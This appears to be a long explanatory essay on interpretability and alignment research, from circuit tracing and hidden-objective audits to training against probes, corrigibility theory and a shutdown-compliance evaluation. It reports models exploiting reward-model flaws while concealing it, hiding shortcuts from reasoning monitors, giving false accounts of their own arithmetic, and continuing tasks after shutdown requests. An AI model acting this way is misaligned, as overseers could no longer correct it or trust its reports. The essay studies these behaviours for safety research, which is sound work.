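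In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the trace, features for Texas became active first and led to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step instead of remembering that Dallas goes with Austin.

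In another example, the model added 36 and 59. One set of features approximated the answer, another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described carrying the one, as children learn at school, but this was not the method it had used.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this does not mean they explained a quarter of the model. Even the successful traces left out much of the computation, and each covered only one prompt. The account of the arithmetic network covers every pair of numbers, but a trace for Dallas does not show what the model does with other cities.

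### Searching for a planted objective

Jonas and Kording could judge neuroscientists' methods because they knew how the chip worked. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a similar test for AI in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by planting an objective in a model and asking other researchers to find it.

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid revealing this. The model also began to exploit flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

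Four teams that did not know the objective had three days to investigate. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

The test shows that outsiders with enough access can find a hidden objective, but not how much interpretability helps, because the winning teams could also search data that contained the invented documents. The teams also knew there was something strange to find. A developer checking an ordinary model would not know whether to keep looking, and nobody would have written documents describing an aim the model acquired by accident.

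*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, repeats the idea with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and denies it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model many varied prompts and read its answers. Some tools that worked well when tested alone did not help the agent. Behaviours taught through documents were easier to find than those taught through demonstrations.

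### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation may pass the same tests. A 2012 essay, *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, argued that the brain's organisation cannot be inferred from its activity because the problem is ill-posed. Researchers might be better able to infer the organisation of an artificial neural network, since they can intervene in it as often as they like.

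Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. An invented case shows how explanations can multiply. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have these activations, and later layers turn them into the answer:

| a | b | Neuron 1 (a + 2b) | Neuron 2 (2a + b) | XOR |
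|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Two explanations fit every row equally well. In one explanation, neuron 1 detects whether at least one input is on, by being 1 or more, and neuron 2 detects whether both are on, by reaching 3. The network then outputs 1 if the first condition holds and the second does not. The other explanation swaps the two neurons' roles.

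An intervention can rule out at least one of these accounts. If we set both inputs to 1 and then force neuron 1 down to 1, the first account predicts an answer of 0, because neuron 2 still indicates that both inputs are on. The second predicts 1, because neuron 1 no longer indicates this.

Méloux and colleagues found that many explanations often pass such tests. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 different circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly when run on their own. Each circuit could be read as logic gates in more than 500 ways on average, which gave over 45,000 explanations. The researchers then tried the stricter method of starting with an algorithm and using interventions to look for it in the network. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether.

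The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of explanations of the first kind rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

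These numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, when the network might just contain spare copies. Their finding that different algorithms can both pass the tests is more serious. The networks are also tiny, and the results might not hold for language models, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks they don't hold to show why.

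One reply is that an explanation does not have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute over a method for locating an algorithm's variables in a network. Critics showed that the method's interventions could activate pathways the network does not normally use, so the resulting explanation might misrepresent how the network works. Defenders answered that the explanation still let people predict and control the network's behaviour.

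Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same evidence depends on what the explanation is for. If a developer wants to stop a model from flattering users and an intervention works, it matters little whether a different explanation would have suggested the same intervention. But suppose two circuits both reproduce a model's answers in every test, and only one includes a part that becomes active in situations nobody tested. A developer who wants to know whether the model is safe in those situations can't just choose the simpler circuit, the way a circuit designer can choose any suitable pair of resistors, because the conclusion has to hold for every explanation that fits the evidence.

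### Full reverse engineering or practical tasks

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain whole networks. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argued for trying, by analogy with biology. Biologists built whole sciences to study cells and brains rather than declaring them "uninterpretable", and those sciences eventually allowed people to intervene in living things. The paper argued that neural networks can be fully reverse-engineered too, with a comparable effort, but acknowledged that most work so far had been on small or toy models.

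Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company Goodfire, adds in the company's *On Optimism for Interpretability* that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because researchers can observe every part and run as many experiments as they want. He guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full time, so slow progress may reflect a lack of effort. Access helps, as the audit suggests, but Jonas and Kording had the same complete access to a far smaller system, and it was not enough without a good idea of what to look for.

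Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, has since changed his mind about how much interpretability can achieve. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast in 2025, summarises him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", because researchers are unlikely to reach a deep and reliable understanding before companies deploy very powerful AI. Nanda still considers interpretability useful as one of several safety methods.

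His team at Google DeepMind announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for those problems. One such task might be to discover an aim that someone has planted in a model. The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and inventing more complicated methods only when those fail.

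Experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. In March 2025, the team reported that simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers that used features from sparse autoencoders, especially on kinds of request absent from the training data. The features might still have described the network more accurately, but they did not help with this task.

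Simple methods have also had practical successes. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. Researchers found and suppressed activations associated with this suspicion, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggested that the suspicion accounted for some of the good behaviour in the tests, although the researchers did not have a full explanation of the model.

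*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues more generally that, because AI is partly an engineering field, understanding is perhaps best measured by whether it makes people better at fixing systems or training new ones. The paper also cautions that showing that a part affects a behaviour does not always enable people to repair that behaviour reliably.

Others think this standard is too narrow. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics would be used. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* concedes that pure research is slow and uncertain, and hard to justify when powerful AI may arrive soon, but objects to judging interpretability tools by their scores on a chosen task.

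The commenter's argument would justify almost any basic research, so it cannot show that this kind deserves more effort than another. A more specific reason to keep some of the ambitious work is that proxy tasks can show which tools find the aims that researchers know how to plant, but a tool may do well on them by detecting traces of the planting. The explanation of the arithmetic network accounts for every answer the network gives, which rules out a second, unsuspected aim. So far, researchers have achieved this only for very small networks, while the practical approach already produces results on models that people use. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the practical approach.

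## Using explanations to shape training

Most interpretability research starts after training. If researchers find a problem in a network, the developers change the training data or the rewards, retrain the network and check it again. Some researchers want to use the same measurements to design the training beforehand, which would turn a method of analysis into a method of synthesis.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) gives this idea a mathematical form. In patterning, a researcher starts with the desired behaviour and tries to work out which training data would produce it, whereas an interpretability researcher starts with a trained network and tries to predict how it will behave on inputs outside its training data.

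### From measurements to training data

A developer can make some kinds of training example count more than others. Let dh be a list of small changes in how much each kind counts, and let dμ be the resulting changes in a list of measurements of the network's internal structure. For small enough changes,

dμ = χ dh.

Here χ is a matrix with a row for each measurement and a column for each kind of example. Each entry gives how much one measurement changes when one kind of example counts slightly more. Wang and Murfet estimate these entries without retraining the network. They nudge its weights at random many times and record whether the measurement and the error on an example tend to rise and fall together.

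To find the data that would produce a desired internal change, they reverse the formula:

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. Many changes to the data may have the same effect, and the pseudoinverse gives the smallest one, measured by the sum of its squares. Suppose a measurement rises by 3 for each unit of extra emphasis on fiction and by 4 for each unit on news. A researcher who wants it to rise by 5 could add 1.67 units of fiction or 1.25 units of news, but the smallest change is 0.6 units of fiction and 0.8 of news.

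Some targets lie outside the range of χ, so no change to the available data can produce them. Suppose a second measurement rises by 6 for fiction and 8 for news, always twice as much as the first. No mixture of the two can then raise the first measurement by 5 and leave the second alone. The pseudoinverse still returns an answer, 0.12 units of fiction and 0.16 of news, which raises the measurements by 1 and 2. This is the closest reachable result, but it is far from the target. If the researcher wants the first measurement to rise by 2 and the second to fall by 1, the pseudoinverse returns zero for both fiction and news.

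Such a target is unrealisable, just as 12 V is unrealisable with a 9 V supply and two resistors. Other kinds of text or a different network design might make it realisable. The formula returns an answer even when the target is unrealisable, so the researcher has to multiply the answer by χ to check whether it reaches the target.

A target can also be reachable but impractical. If the second measurement moved almost exactly twice as much as the first, separating them would take an enormous change in the data, which would break the assumption that dh is small. A small error in χ could also ruin the result. The same instability makes many identification problems ill-posed.

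### Speeding up or preventing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tested the method on a language model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They measured how much the model's error grew, on average, when they varied one head's weights and kept everything else fixed.

Earlier research had found that this model has an induction circuit, which helps it continue repeated text. Suppose a passage contains "the cat" and later "the". A head in the first layer marks each word with the word before it, so it marks "cat" with "the". At the second "the", a head in the second layer finds the word with that mark and predicts "cat" again.

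One of the main patterns in χ linked this circuit to repeated text in the training data, so the formula for targeting the circuit reduced to raising or lowering the importance of the repeated words. Wang and Murfet multiplied the importance of the words most strongly linked to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting.

The circuit hardly formed with a factor of 0, and it formed earlier than usual with factors of 2 and 4. Normally trained models had one or sometimes two induction heads, while models trained with a factor of 4 often had three. In the models that the researchers compared, every change to the data had the side effect of making predictions of ordinary text somewhat worse. Removing the repeated text also affected how the heads responded to numbers and parts of words.

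The experiment shows that χ can identify data that matter to a circuit, but the experiment is an easy test of the inverse formula. Researchers already knew that this circuit was associated with repeated text, and a model is unlikely to learn to continue repetitions if they don't count in training.

### Choosing between two rules

The second experiment used networks that classify strings of up to 40 brackets as correct or incorrect. In a correct string, such as (()()), every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. A network could learn to check this nesting, or it could learn to check only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The two rules give different answers for strings such as ))((, but the training set contains none of these, so both rules fit every example.

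Networks trained on these data sometimes learn one rule and sometimes the other. Researchers find out which rule a network learned by testing it on the kind of string the training set left out. The score is close to 1 if the network checks nesting and close to 0 if it only counts.

Wang and Murfet theorise that training tends to favour the rule that leaves the network's weights more room to vary. They measure this with the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the set of weight settings near a solution shrinks as their error is restricted to a smaller margin above the minimum. If halving a small margin leaves an eighth of the settings, λ is 3, because 2³ = 8. When two solutions fit n examples equally well, a Bayesian calculation favours the one with the lower λ by odds of roughly n^d, where d is the difference between the two values. With 200,000 examples, a difference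 of 0.5 gives odds of about 450 to 1. Ordinary training is not a Bayesian calculation, and Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence between the two as a hypothesis with some evidence.

In this experiment, χ has one row for each rule. Its entries show how much λ for that rule changes when a particular string counts more. To favour nesting, the researchers want to lower its λ and raise the λ for counting. If the two rows are uncorrelated and equally large, the formula becomes

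dh ∝ χ(counting) − χ(nesting).

The researchers calculated this difference for 1,024 training strings, using networks that had already learned one rule or the other. Two types of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings, such as (()))), would be correct without an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. The theory predicted that more of these would favour counting.
- "Almost equal" strings, such as ))(), have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and the closing brackets tend to come too early. The theory predicted that more of these would favour nesting.

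Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives a network no evidence about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on the original data and 100 on each altered version.

| Training data | Mean score on the left-out strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. The other change moved the average towards nesting, but much less decisively.

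It also worked in a way the researchers had not intended. They had chosen the "almost equal" strings to raise λ for counting. When they measured λ on the new data, it had fallen for both rules, and much further for nesting. The strings had made nesting easier instead of making counting harder. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for a formula about tiny changes. The new strings replaced about 67,000 of the 100,000 incorrect strings in the training set.

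The result still shows that measurements inside a network can help researchers choose between rules that ordinary training data cannot distinguish. But the researchers had networks that followed each rule, and strings that revealed which rule a new network had learned. A developer who worries that a model will acquire a hidden aim may have neither. They could train a model to have such an aim and measure that model, but different data might affect an aim that arose by accident.

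Another obstacle is that calculating χ for the language model took about 500 times as much computation as training it. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models get larger, and note that a team including Murfet has already measured λ in models on the scale of a billion weights. Steering such a model would be a further step. The summary of *Patterning* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, mentions tests in only "two small networks".

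### Intentional design

In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire set out a broader plan, called intentional design, in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Goodfire compares ordinary training to a control system without feedback, because developers mostly find out what a model has learned after training it. Goodfire wants to observe what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep.

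The essay gives the example of text in which a model does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. A model trained on enough of this text gets better at mathematics but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to split the change one such text would make to the model into features. Some features concerned mathematics, and others concerned pirates, encouraging language, or phrases beginning with "So". A developer could then keep the mathematics and discard the rest. Goodfire imagines that a language model with a written constitution would eventually make this choice for every example.

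Deleting the pirate features from each change does not work, because the training data still favour pirate talk and the model learns it through other parts of the network. Goodfire's researchers therefore try to change what training favours instead of blocking its effects.

In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath illustrates this with a technique called inoculation prompting. Suppose a model is going to learn to cheat on a flawed set of tasks. If its instructions forbid cheating, it may also learn to ignore instructions. If they say that cheating is acceptable on these tasks, it can cheat while still following instructions, so the bad habit is less likely to spread to other tasks.

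Goodfire says it has algorithms that can select what a model learns, but it has not published most of them. McGrath says this is partly for commercial reasons and partly so that the company can turn back if a technique proves dangerous. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge the broader claims. According to the essay, current techniques work only on fairly simple behaviours and small circuits.

### Fewer false claims

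The main published result concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights, about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. They had a stronger model with web search check the claims in its answers. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict the results of these checks.

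When a probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma to keep, withdraw or correct it. During training, other probes scored Gemma's response, and these scores formed part of its reward. This cost about $3,800 over the first 300 steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having a stronger model check everything.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The reduction had three sources:

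| Source | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Corrections placed in the answer, which made later false claims less common | 35 |
| Corrections that dealt with the flagged claims themselves | 13 |
| Fewer false claims from the retrained model before any correction | 10 |

Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes while the model writes. The original model already had roughly 30% fewer hallucinations when it was given the same monitoring and corrections were placed in its answers. The best result also required generating 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and choosing among them. The probes still missed 44% of the hallucinations.

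The retrained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so the 10-point reduction did not come from making fewer claims. Its scores on most standard tests hardly changed. The same stronger model supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, so its grades could have repeated mistakes in its labels, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

The experiment shows that an analysis tool can supply a useful score for a search, but this is far from letting developers choose what a model learns from each example.

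### When the measurement becomes a target

Training can improve a model's score on a probe by removing the behaviour that the probe detects, or by changing the behaviour so that the probe misses it. In the second case, the problem remains, but developers can no longer use the probe to notice it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed using interpretability like a test set, which developers keep out of training so that it provides an independent check. Critics of Goodfire fear that training on interpretability would spoil this check. They point out that developers who train a model, examine it and try again have not directly optimised its internals to look good.

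Google has measured a similar effect on a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. The model's use of terms related to shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

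Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If these signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number that the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before. The run with the penalty was small and did not contribute to any product, but it suggests that someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

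### Goodfire's replies

Goodfire agrees that the simplest way of training against a probe fails. The training algorithm calculates how to change the model's activations to lower the probe's reading, and it can usually do this without changing the model's behaviour. Prasad and colleagues instead attached the reward probes to a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processed the responses of the model in training, and that model received only a score. It could fool the probes only by writing bad corrections that the copy represented as good ones.

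Learning to correct its mistakes seems to have been easier for the model than learning to fool the probes. The reward probes selected equally good corrections whether they read the frozen copy's activations or the retrained model's. McGrath says his team never saw the model learn to fool the probes, though it became incoherent if training went on too long.

The frozen copy cannot be the whole explanation, because a model can also learn to hide its behaviour when it receives only a score. OpenAI researchers found this in 2025 when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat. A model can easily leave the plan out of its reasoning and still carry it out. Writing a false correction that another model represents as true is probably harder. The risk therefore depends on how easily the measurement can change without the behaviour changing.

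McGrath says the research group FAR.AI found in related experiments that this approach works only if the probe is accurate. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, adds that some of FAR.AI's setups taught models to hide the behaviour.

To keep an independent check, Goodfire proposes using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. The training tools must use little compute because they run throughout training. A developer needs to test a finished model thoroughly only once before release, so the testing tools can be much slower. They could include AI agents that investigate the model at length, or models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

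Critics reply that training may push the unwanted behaviour into parts of the model that nobody understands, where the testing tools may miss it too. They think choosing among the parts of a change is safe only if researchers can identify and correctly interpret all of them, which they cannot yet do. Goodfire partly concedes this. Its essay says the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent information, which limits how independent a second tool can be, and it describes every proposed solution as hypothetical.

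Some defenders of the general idea point to human compassion. People can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, which suggests that the brain attaches rewards to some of its own beliefs. Compassion usually lasts for life, so this arrangement can apparently be stable. But nobody knows how to build the equivalent into a neural network, and the example does not show that Goodfire's methods are as stable.

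Researchers can use a web search to check whether a model has hallucinated. They have no comparable way to check whether a model is deceiving them, so they would depend much more on the measurement they had trained against. Balsam says he would not currently recommend these techniques for making a model less deceptive. McGrath would not yet use them on the most advanced models. He would first want to plant problems, as in the earlier audits, and test whether investigators can still find them after this kind of training.

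This caution addresses the immediate worry better than the proposal to separate the tools. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to develop techniques that other companies might use less carefully.

### Networks trained to be easier to read

Developers can also restrict a network's structure during training to make it easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the weights had to be zero. Each neuron had only a few connections, so the researchers had fewer paths to trace.

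For example, a model completing computer code has to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. In one sparse model, one neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head carried this information to the end of the text. On average, the sparse models' circuits for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

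A weight of zero removes a connection, so training cannot satisfy this restriction just by fooling a detector. However, sparse weights do not guarantee that a person will understand what remains. Anthropic researchers encountered a related problem in 2022 with a network designed to have fewer neurons active at once. The share of neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning rose from 35% to 60%, but an extra step that restored the network's performance also let it carry some features in a form that was harder to read.

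Gao and colleagues found that, for a network of a given size, making the weights sparser made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger networks improved the trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, which gives developers a strong reason to keep using the tangled networks that Flint expected search to produce. Gao and colleagues suggested using sparse models to help explain ordinary ones, but their results were preliminary.

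## Which alignment agendas are synthesis problems

Goodfire's researchers can use the same probe to examine a finished model or to train a new one, so a tool does not by itself make a project analysis or synthesis. That depends on the problem the researchers want to solve. It is a synthesis problem if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Is the system still to be produced?
- Is there a specification that someone fixed beforehand?
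- Would any other system that meets the specification do as well?
- Could the answer be that no such system exists?

This test turns the definitions of synthesis and identification into four questions. It does not come from the alignment literature, but it gives the expected result in settled cases. An engineer who needs 3 V from a 9 V supply answers yes to all four, while a radiologist looking for a tumour answers no to all four, because the tumour is already there, nobody specified it, another image that fits the X-ray readings might be wrong, and something must have caused the readings. Asking only whether the system is still to be produced would not be enough, because Braitenberg's vehicles did not exist when he started inventing them, yet he had no specification to meet.

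The questions also expose faults in a specification. It is underspecified if developers would reject some system that meets it. It is too vague to check strictly if nobody can say what would show that no system meets it. An agenda whose specification has either fault may still be a synthesis problem, but a badly posed one.

### An agent that accepts shutdown

Corrigibility research comes closest to a textbook synthesis problem. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. The paper studies the simplest correction, shutting the system down with a button. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and an agent that maximises almost any such function can usually score higher by staying on. The agent therefore has a reason to disable the button or deceive whoever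 might press it.

The programmers have one utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

- shuts down if someone presses the button;
- has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it;
- has no incentive to press it or cause someone else to;
- builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
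- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The obvious combination uses the normal function until someone presses the button, then gives a fixed reward for shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that this fails if the reward is too low or too high. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but doing either reduces the value of its normal work to 9.

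| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row, where shutdown and normal work are worth about the same. Even then, winning a lottery would make normal work worth more, and the agent would again have an incentive to avoid shutdown.

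Utility indifference adjusts the reward to keep the two outcomes equal. The idea goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system that turned against people. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, the agent receives an extra payment when someone presses the button:

f = E(normal utility, if unpressed) − E(shutdown utility, if pressed),

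where E is the expected value, given the agent's action. The agent then shuts down when told to, and will not pay anything to change the chance of a press. But it also will not pay anything to keep the button useful. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it will not accept even a tiny delay to make the machines obey shutdown commands.

The agent also behaves as though nobody will ever press the button, which can lead it to press the button itself. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the formula gives this plan a value of 10. An agent without access to its own button might instead do something destructive after bad luck, so that people shut it down.

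Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide open". They also warned against adding penalties for deception, because an agent that still had a reason to deceive would look for methods the penalties did not cover.

### Proposals and impossibility results since 2015

One proposal makes the agent uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described an example in 2017, the off-switch game. Suppose a robot's plan has a 70% chance of being worth 20 to a person and a 30% chance of being worth -30. Acting at once is worth 5 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 14 if the person lets only good plans proceed, so the robot waits. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that the shutdown problem is a special case of an assistance game in which every action also carries a shutdown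 instruction.

This works only if the robot is already trying to serve the person. Soares and colleagues had given the example of a system that maximises people's inner satisfaction but is unsure which drugs produce the most. It would learn more about drugs, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if it stays on will reliably try to prevent shutdown, and one that prefers what it expects after shutdown will try to cause it. Thornley instead proposed agents that have no preference between futures of different lengths. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind in grid games. The agents learned to choose different lengths about equally often and to collect coins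 well within each length.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's design makes agents pass up gains. Suppose a game lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five and collect more coins. An ordinary agent always extends the game, while Thornley's does so only half the time, however many coins are at stake. Thorstad also doubts that the theorem shows shutdown to be hard when it matters most, because its agents have not received a request to stop, and an urgent request would be evidence that continuing is dangerous. This is a good reply for agents that care what people want, but developers want a shutdown button partly in case an agent doesn't care.

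Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, claims to avoid the loss of performance. In Hudson's example, an agent wants to reach a target. The direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a detour leads to a button that disables such requests. Hudson first lets the agent refuse requests at no cost, so that the detour is no longer worthwhile. The agent's reward is then what it predicts each route would earn if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. With invented values and a bonus of 0.5:

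| Choice | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 6 | 10.5 |
| Detour, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. It considers only the reward for its current choice, so it has no reason to protect its goal for later. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal that does not itself include self-preservation, although disabling the requests must reduce the agent's reward at least slightly. The method worked in grid games, and instructions based on it made language models much less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down.

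*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in a certain class of environments. In these environments, shutdown gives no reward, some catastrophes give a positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward to receive more than twice the usual maximum forever. Nayebi's alternative scores deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and usefulness separately, with much larger weights on the safety scores. Suppose waiting for permission scores +1 for deference, acting without it scores −1, and the weight is 100. Acting without permission then lowers the total by 200 points compared with waiting, so waiting is always better if the other scores can't make up the difference. The weighted total is still one number, so the improvement seems to come from what the agent is scored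 on.

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent that attackers have modified will ever stop being corrigible. As with the halting problem, developers can respond by accepting only agents they can check, and Nayebi shows that checking is feasible over a limited number of steps.

These results rule out agents built from certain parts, much as a voltage divider cannot turn 9 V into 12 V, and the newer proposals change the parts. But those proposals specify goals, while developers find networks by search and cannot simply install a goal. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved in 2023 that shutdown can be a rare choice in new situations if training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad replies that this assumption is implausible, because networks apply what they have learned to similar situations. Christiano has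 argued that training could make corrigibility stable, since a mostly corrigible system would help to correct its remaining faults. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures instead that agents usually treat their goals as settled, but acknowledges that no result yet shows which view is right.

### Training to a written document

Developers of language models mostly specify behaviour in prose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic asks Claude, for example, not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down, though Claude may openly disagree. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the document mostly replaces rigid rules with principles but keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

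Anthropic uses its constitution to produce training examples and to rank responses. In a typical version of this method, one model writes several answers, another judges which best fits the constitution, and training makes similar answers more likely. This is synthesis by search, with a score that depends on how the judging model interprets the constitution.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates what OpenAI wants to achieve from what it wants a model to do. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue that goal on their own initiative. An engineer similarly distinguishes the purpose of an aircraft from the specification of its fuel pump.

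Both documents describe models that the companies still have to train, so this is a synthesis problem. It is less well posed than the shutdown problem. A model that followed the text only when it expected someone to check would pass the same tests as a sincere one, but developers would not consider it as good. No one can prove that a long prose document is unrealisable, either. If training fails, the document's requirements may be incompatible, or the search may have missed a suitable model.

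Failure may also be hard to recognise. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion of the document, worried that if Claude did something alarming, it could offer a complicated ethical justification that would convince some of Anthropic's staff. Staff might then disagree about whether the training had gone wrong, whereas disobedience by a model trained simply to obey would be obvious. The objection has force wherever the document relies on judgement. But simple obedience is also flawed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. It describes designing a corrigible agent with ethical limits against misuse as an unsolved problem.

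### Testing part of a specification

Behavioural evaluations test what a finished model does in chosen situations. This is verification, but it covers only part of what developers want and only a sample of the allowed environments.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models stop when told to. They took records of AI agents working on programming and computer tasks, inserted a shutdown request partway through, and recorded what each model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests, combining the seven models with 50 tasks from each of three collections, six kinds of request and ten insertion points.

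The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests in one collection, 3.6% in another and 1.4% in the third, which came from real developers' conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7%. Some models continued even after confirming the signature, often to finish the task. When Kimi K3 was told that the budget was nearly spent and that it should stop, it replied that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

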